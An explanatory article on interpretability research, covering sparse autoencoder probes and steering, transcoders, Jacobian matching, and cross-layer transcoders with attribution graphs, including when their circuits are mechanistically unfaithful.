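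Sparse autoencoder features also often generalised worse than simple baselines. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.) The feature's AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues made this change, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that combined information from all the tokens, the share dropped to 8.7%. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as part of a pattern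 in which promising results disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes with about 20 features could fit the training data but lost accuracy on the unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

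The autoencoder's reconstruction discards some relevant information. A linear probe trained on it scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations. This explains only part of the gap. The team suggests that the dictionary may lack the right features, or that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect dictionary would give a poor sparse probe, so the result is clearer evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against the features themselves.

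### Steering a model

Probing tests whether features carry information about a concept, while steering tests whether they affect what the model writes. In a steering test, researchers set a feature to a high value while the model generates text, then check whether the text is about the concept the feature is thought to represent.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of existing autoencoder features. A language model gave each steered answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

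Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further on examples. Autoencoders also did worse than a very simple method called difference-in-means, which computes

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

and adds a multiple of w to the activations. They lost to the same method at detecting concepts. Difference-in-means had an advantage, since it used labelled examples of each concept while the autoencoder relied on an automatically written label for one of its features. If the label was wrong, the feature would fail the test even if it had a clear effect of its own.

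Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this is largely what happened. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, then kept the 50 best pairs from those that passed two further filters. They tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters. In one example, an "alcohol" feature led the model to translate "good evening" into French correctly and then add a warning to drink responsibly.

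When the same researchers tested 100 random features with the original automatic labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench, so better selection and labelling do make a difference. But the comparison with LoRA isn't direct, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and the new scores come from concepts chosen to match the features well. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier, and it still beat the features. The method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B. It also needs tagged text, which could be used to compute a difference-in-means vector for the same concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare the two. Their results are better evidence that some features have the effects their labels suggest than that autoencoders are the best way to steer. Research on the method continues, for example in *Information-Theoretic Design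 of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026).

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

After its probing experiments, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues were concerned less by their own result, which they did not consider decisive, than by how few tasks researchers had found on which autoencoders clearly beat a good baseline. One exception was preventing a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), but they considered such cases rather niche. They planned to turn to comparing related models and studying reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept autoencoders as a tool and still saw value in work on specific faults, such as the Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given that December, described the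 team's broader move away from complete reverse engineering and towards work it could test on tasks tied to concrete safety goals.

The best remaining case for autoencoders is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Every probing and steering test above starts with a known concept, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples, while autoencoders need no labels. When Smith and colleagues inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their final probes, which helped the linear probe as well. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem without the features.

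Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a punctuation feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They also suspected that many labels were wrong in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because one feature's predictions didn't match them. A panel of three language models rejected some of the labels, and on those sentences this single feature was more accurate than logistic regression.

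They later found that logistic regression could have exposed both problems. When they ran the probe for detecting ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A simple method was therefore enough, though this doesn't show that anyone would have thought to use it this way. A single probe combines all the cues it relies on, whereas a dictionary can list them separately. But these discoveries concern datasets, not the mechanisms of the models. Smith and colleagues point out that a researcher could find such flaws even with a dictionary trained on a different model from the one under study.

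## Transcoders: imitating what one layer computes

A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate one layer of a larger network, usually an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a single wide hidden layer, in which only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers call these entries features, as they do in a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder is given the same vector it has to reproduce, so it can succeed without representing how the model computed that vector.

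If x is the MLP's input, the original design computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

These are the equations of an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, except for the target. Feature i has an encoder row e_i and a decoder column d_i, but the encoder now reads from the MLP's input and the decoder writes to its output. The more strongly the input points along e_i, the more of d_i the feature adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron has much the same form, but a transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons and keeps far fewer of them active, in the hope that each will have a single meaning.

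### Fixed connection strengths

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) published the first rigorous evaluation of transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They wanted explanations that hold for more than one input. For example, an ablation on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether there are sentences where the Polish feature is active and the later one is not. Such questions are hard to answer with autoencoder features, because the path between two such features runs through the MLP's neurons.

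Transcoders remove those neurons from the path. Take a feature j in a later layer. If r is the residual stream just before that layer's MLP, the feature's activation is ReLU(e_j · r + b_j). While the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so the activation is simply e_j · r + b_j. Because r is a running sum, every earlier attention head and MLP makes its own separate contribution to e_j · r. The contribution of one earlier MLP is e_j · MLP(x). If that MLP's transcoder is accurate, then

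MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec

and the contribution of feature i to feature j is

f_i × (d_i · e_j)

The first factor depends on the input, while the second comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every input. The formula omits the normalisation that most transformers apply before each MLP.

For example, suppose a later feature has the encoder (1, 0.5, −1) and a bias of −0.5, and two earlier features, A and B, have the decoders (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The connection strengths are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for A and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 for B. On one input, A has an activation of 3 and B of 1, so they contribute 3.0 and −0.5. If the rest of the stream contributes 0.4, the later feature's activation is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.4. On another input, the connection strengths and the rest of the stream's contribution are the same, but A has an activation of 0.5 and B of 2. The sum is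 then 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the later feature is inactive.

Information can also reach a feature from an earlier token, through an attention head. Let a be the proportion of its attention that the head gives to the earlier token, and let the matrix W_OV describe what it copies. A feature i at the earlier token then contributes

f_i × a × (e_j · W_OV d_i)

Here too, the last factor is fixed. If that factor is 1.5, the feature's activation is 2, and the head gives that token 80% of its attention, the contribution is 1.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 2.4. However, the method takes the attention weight *a* as given, so it traces what the head copied but not why the head attended to that token, which may be half of the mechanism.

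To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, compute all the contributions to it, keep the largest and repeat this for each feature they kept. They can also interpret a feature without example text by comparing its encoder with the initial vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

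They tested the method by interpreting features without reading any text that activated them. For one feature in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, they traced what contributed to its activation on an input they knew only by its number. Features for semicolons contributed at the current token, a feature for years one token earlier, a surname feature two tokens earlier and a feature for an opening bracket six tokens earlier. They predicted that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. They then looked at its top examples, which included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is good evidence that the traced connections explain when a transcoder feature activates, although it doesn't test whether the MLPs compute their outputs in the same way. The researchers also used transcoders to re-examine how GPT-2 small compares years.

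A strong connection isn't always an important one, because the directions of unrelated features overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the effects of this overlap in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. One transcoder feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, yet its largest connections are to output tokens in Arabic script. These connections either had little effect on the model's predictions or made them worse.

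The three researchers then ranked all connections by an estimate of how much each one changes the output probabilities over a large body of text. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and this ranking worked far better than ranking by strength. So a researcher can calculate the strengths from the weights alone, but has to run the model on data to learn which connections matter. Written out separately, the connections in this tiny model number about 331 million, and removing 70% would still leave about 100 million.

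### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced an MLP's output with a transcoder's prediction or an autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured how much the model's loss rose. At the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as autoencoders or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. But they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned autoencoders might have matched the transcoders.

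They also rated 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which method had produced them. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four autoencoder features. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. Sixteen of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features.

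Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison with TopK versions of both methods. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a matrix that acts directly on the input:

TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The skip matrix helps because a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, while an MLP can respond along many more. The matrix supplies the part of the MLP's response that is linear and the same on every input, leaving the features to represent the rest.

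The researchers scored each feature's automatically generated description by how accurately it predicts which passages activate that feature (guessing would give 50%). They also measured the rise in loss, as in the earlier study.

| Model (active features) | Description accuracy: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Rise in loss: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
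| Pythia-160M (32) | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M (64) | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M (32) | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (32) | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B (32) | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better than autoencoders on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders were easier to describe than autoencoders but, unlike in the earlier study, raised the loss more. One of those loss figures looks unreliable, because the loss rose when the number of active features went from 32 to 64, and it should have fallen. But a separate evaluation of six layers of Pythia-160M gave the same ordering, apart from a tie in the first layer. Plain transcoders could plausibly be somewhat less accurate, because predicting an output is harder than copying it.

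Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should switch from autoencoders on MLP outputs to skip transcoders. The lower loss is a solid argument for this, though some of the reduction comes from the skip matrix, which has no features and which they left for others to interpret. The matrix doesn't interfere with calculating connection strengths, because it is fixed and linear. The higher description accuracy is weaker evidence, because Heap and colleagues got high scores of this kind even from random networks.

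On other tests, the methods had similar probing accuracy, and transcoders showed about as much absorption as autoencoders. Changing the target doesn't remove the sparsity constraint that causes absorption. The absorption results were very noisy, though. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the rates were 18% for the autoencoder, 83% for the transcoder and 45% for the skip transcoder, while in the next layer tested they were all between 30% and 37%.

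None of these tests shows whether either method finds the units the network really uses. *Sparse Transformer* tests this on a language model built so that its units are known in advance. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, and then found the decoder direction most similar to each neuron's output vector.

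The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's error was also lower, at 1% of the output's variance against 3.8%. This is surprising because the autoencoder had the easier task. Its input was the same output it had to reconstruct, and the true vectors were a solution available to it. Apparently many other sets of directions reconstruct the outputs nearly as well, and the autoencoder learned one of those. A transcoder's directions must also fit the conditions under which each neuron becomes active, which rules out many wrong answers.

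The transcoder had the same form as the layer it imitated, which might have given it an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers changed the number of active features and tried the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The transcoder scored higher every time, for example by 0.661 to 0.378 with four active features. But every version still shared the MLP's form, a single wide layer with few active units. An ordinary MLP has many active neurons on each input, and may have no short list of true features for a transcoder to recover.

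### A memorised input

A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different computation, in which case it lacks mechanistic faithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case. The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which two ReLU neurons per entry can do exactly:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, most entries of x are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input appear repeatedly, in one experiment as 5% of the data. This input, p, has a 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder now learned an extra feature that contributes

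p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

where λ is a learned scale, not the penalty weight. The feature responds to p and outputs p, so it has memorised an input that has no special role in the layer.

The sparsity penalty favours the memorising feature because it can handle p alone, whereas the faithful solution uses three active features, one for each entry equal to 1. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the memorising feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1 and its output is (1, 1, 1) in the first three entries. It is inactive whenever at most two of the first three input entries are nonzero, because their sum is then no more than 2.

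The penalty falls only if the three ordinary features output 0 on p, and in Olah's experiment training rotated them so that they did. For example, ReLU(x₁) can become ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with the other two changed in the same way. On p, each ReLU's input is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so its output is 0. On (1, 0, 0), the first feature still correctly outputs 1. But on (1, 1, 0), the first two features output 0.4 each and the memorising feature outputs 0, so the transcoder outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0) where the layer outputs (1, 1, 0). Such inputs are rare in sparse data, so the average error stays low and would not reveal the problem.

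Memorising p reduces the number of active features by two each time p appears. The effect on the training objective therefore grows with both the frequency of p and the weight of the sparsity penalty. Olah found that the product of the two determines whether memorising features form. Without the penalty, memorising p would not improve the objective, because the faithful solution already has no error.

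Olah presents this as a preliminary result, and a toy problem doesn't show how common such features are in transcoders of language models. But language data contains many repeated passages, and every transcoder is trained to be sparse. However, a transcoder imitates one layer at a time, with a single nonlinear step, so it has less room to use a different algorithm from the model's than a substitute for the whole network would have.

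### Matching Jacobians

Although the two computations agree on p, they respond differently to small changes around it. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same. In the transcoder, the memorising feature's activation rises by 0.1, so all three outputs do. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of these local responses, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. For the first three entries at p, the two Jacobians are

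J_MLP = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

J_TC = [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Here six entries differ by 1, so it equals 6.

Computing it directly would be far too expensive for a real model. If the stream vector has 4,096 entries, the Jacobian has nearly 17 million, and they change with every token. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and compares the results:

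‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

Backpropagation computes these products efficiently, without computing the matrices themselves. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average over many vectors approaches the full squared difference. In the example, suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries are all equal give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6.

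With this term in the objective, the memorising feature disappeared from Olah's toy transcoder, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly rotated. However, a feature's effect on the Jacobian depends on its weights, while its L1 penalty depends on its activation. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has an activation of only 0.01 when x₁ is 1, but its slope is 1. Training can therefore add features with large weights and very negative biases, which correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the output or the penalty. Olah reports that a penalty based on tanh helps significantly, because it is closer to counting active features. Another option is to penalise each feature's contribution to the Jacobian as well.

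If the model uses superposition, matching the Jacobian exactly isn't even desirable. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When only that feature is present, all ten neurons are active, and the Jacobian includes all their responses. Olah expects one strong direction of response, which belongs to the feature, and nine weak ones that are by-products of sharing neurons. An exact match would have to reproduce those nine as well, which would complicate the transcoder's description of the layer without making it more informative.

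In real models, the match between a transcoder and the layer it imitates is far from perfect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured it at about 0.3 in one case, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, attribute part of the problem to the design, because a plain transcoder's Jacobian can't have more independent directions than there are active features. They also argue that transcoders break a computation into too many small pieces. In earlier work they had found features that each handled one specific kind of sum, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, where the model probably uses a more general procedure.

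Their alternative replaces features with whole matrices, only a few of which are active on any input:

Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here φ is the activation function, U_t V_t is matrix t, and e_t and b_t determine when it is active. Each active matrix can respond along dozens or hundreds of directions. For the same number of parameters and active units, this design had a much lower error than transcoders on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in another model its Jacobian was substantially closer to the MLP's. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports that a related design has a similar advantage over both plain and skip transcoders. But these matrices don't write to fixed directions in the stream, so the product d_i · e_j is no longer defined. To trace a circuit, Lindsey and colleagues had to train sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and work out which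 matrices carried each connection.

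## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Tracing a behaviour through separate transcoders, one for each MLP, produces long, repetitive circuits because models often write the same information in many layers. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this repetition by letting each feature read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

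*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps from one prompt to the model's next token.

### One feature for many layers

In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow quickly from layer to layer, and each layer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size. Anything an early layer wrote therefore shrinks in later copies unless other layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic saw this repeated writing with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

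If x_ℓ is the residual stream that layer ℓ reads, that layer's features have the activations

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

and the reconstruction of its MLP output adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier ones write there:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Training adjusts all layers together to minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖D_i‖ a_i)

Here y_ℓ is the true MLP output, c is a constant, and the second sum runs over every feature in every layer. The vector D_i concatenates all the directions that feature i writes. Since tanh rises steeply and then levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features.

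The extra decoders increase the compute needed for training. With 17 MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder needs 153 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders need 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary of 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours. They trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token, compared with about 21.7% and 235 features for the largest Haiku dictionary.

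Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The research model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

### From a prompt to a graph

A replacement that matches the model half the time can't be used to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add a constant equal to the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. On that prompt, the corrected copy reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the features' thresholds.

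The nodes of the graph are the active features at each token, the initial vectors of the tokens, the errors and the most likely next tokens. Each edge is a contribution like those Dunefsky and colleagues calculated for ordinary transcoders. The main difference is that, on the direct path through the residual stream, the later feature's encoder is applied to the sum of everything the earlier feature writes before that layer. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there.

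Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Each number is then a share of that node's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and summing over all paths gives one node's influence on another. If A is the matrix of shares, the matrix of influences is

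B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Finally, they group features that play the same role in the prompt. In one prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. Groups are often easier to interpret than single features, because large dictionaries split concepts finely. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough, so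 the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" contains several parallel routes. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum. For example, features for "about 30" and "about 59" help activate one for "a sum of about 92". Together, the last digit and the approximate size determine the answer, 95.

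The feature for the pair of digits is a necessary intermediate step, because a single feature that took the two numbers directly as input could not respond to every sum of 5 without also responding to some sums of 4 or 6. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each number, so the scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two scores are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too.

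Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the sign of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left most of the size route intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had combined the correct tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment is stronger evidence for separate routes than for any exact account of how they combine.

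### Testing the graphs

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained errors. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score also gives partial credit for paths that include errors. It is the average share of a node's input that does not come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

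Suppose the output gets three quarters of its input from feature X and one quarter from feature Y. Half of X's input comes from an error node and half from tokens, while all of Y's comes from tokens. The replacement score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. In the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1, X of 0.75 and Y of 0.25, so the score is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 2 ≈ 0.81.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for separate transcoders. In the Copenhagen example, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. These figures come from single graphs, but the cross-layer transcoder also did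 better on average over a larger set of prompts, and both kinds of transcoder did better than neurons with their weak activations removed.

A graph can score well on both measures and still describe steps that the original model doesn't take. To check for this, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the other features changed in the original model. The graph's influence values predicted these changes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement is automatic because, when attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is the same linear calculation that produced the edge, so only the indirect effects further along test the graph.

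A more demanding test was to make the same change in the corrected copy and the original, and compare their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew from layer to layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction, so claims about one step in a graph are safer than claims about a long chain.

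The case studies are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their values, because setting them to zero changed too little. They also chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient. These diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

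### What frozen attention leaves out

Like the circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, attribution graphs don't explain why a head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the likely mechanism, the two-head circuit for repeated text, which earlier methods could find.

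The same gap can hide the main step of a harder task. When the model is asked which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it correctly answers B. The graph attributes this answer to features on the letter B in the question, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers inspected the model further and found three features that mark correct options and affect the answer, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

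In principle, the method extends to attention. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to an earlier token s from the current token t is

x_t · W_QK x_s

where W_QK is a fixed matrix. Since both vectors are approximately sums of feature directions, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one at each token. With 100 active features at each, that makes 10,000 terms for a single head and a single pair of tokens. Several heads may also share the work, in which case no single head's terms would make sense alone. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that sparse features for attention layers, or substitutes for whole attention layers, would make the list manageable.

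The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when it recognises a name, so explaining why it invents an answer requires finding out why those features are inactive. Errors can also obscure a whole computation. In the graph of the model's refusal of a scrambled-letter request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were errors.

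### A network whose second step disappears

Letting features write to later layers also risks skipping intermediate steps, because a feature in an early layer can produce a later layer's output directly. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case on their Copenhagen prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the graph is mechanistically unfaithful.

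Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network where the true steps are certain. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The researchers set the weights by hand. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

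g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer was trained on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything, but the second layer's transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

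The cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the expression is true, and the other four detect that one of the comparisons is false. A single layer can do this because there are only 16 inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15 inputs, so a feature of this form could write i directly. The learned features overlap more than this, and some cancel the others where the answer should be false.

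If we ablate e on the first row by setting it to 0 between the two layers, the real network computes i as ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but the transcoder's value for i stays at 1 because it depends only on a, b, c and d. Olah's memorising transcoder also gave correct outputs by the wrong mechanism, but within a single layer.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty, which is tanh(c ‖D_i‖ a_i). Suppose that c and the activation are both 1 and that the feature writes a direction of length 1 to one layer. The penalty is then tanh(1) = 0.76. If the feature also writes a direction of length 1 to a second layer, the joined vector has length √2 and the penalty rises to 0.89. Activating a separate feature in the second layer instead would bring the total to 1.52. For ten layers, the penalty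 is about 1.00 with one feature and 7.6 with ten.

The same low penalty lets a cross-layer transcoder merge seven Copenhagen features into one. No term in the training objective distinguishes a repeated feature from a skipped step. In the toy network, a faithful description of a true input needs an active feature in each layer, while the lookup table needs only one in total.

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shift in real models. In GPT-2 small, they trained both kinds of transcoder with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained together on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced the model's top prediction on memorised passages, ordinary text and their own prompts, using existing transcoders of both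 kinds. Nearly all the attribution in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders it built up steadily with depth.

Neither result proves that steps are missing, because if a model computes something early and then only amplifies it, a correct cross-layer transcoder would also place the feature early. The best evidence from a real model is a case study in which Gemma continues the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Using separate transcoders, the researchers found features for words related to selling and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Reversing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

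The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and mostly linked the output to features for individual tokens. This suggests pure memorisation, while the other graph suggests general grammar with a memorised correction. Lange and colleagues say they can't be certain which account is right. But the verb features affect Gemma on unfamiliar text, so the cross-layer graph probably leaves out a real part of the mechanism.

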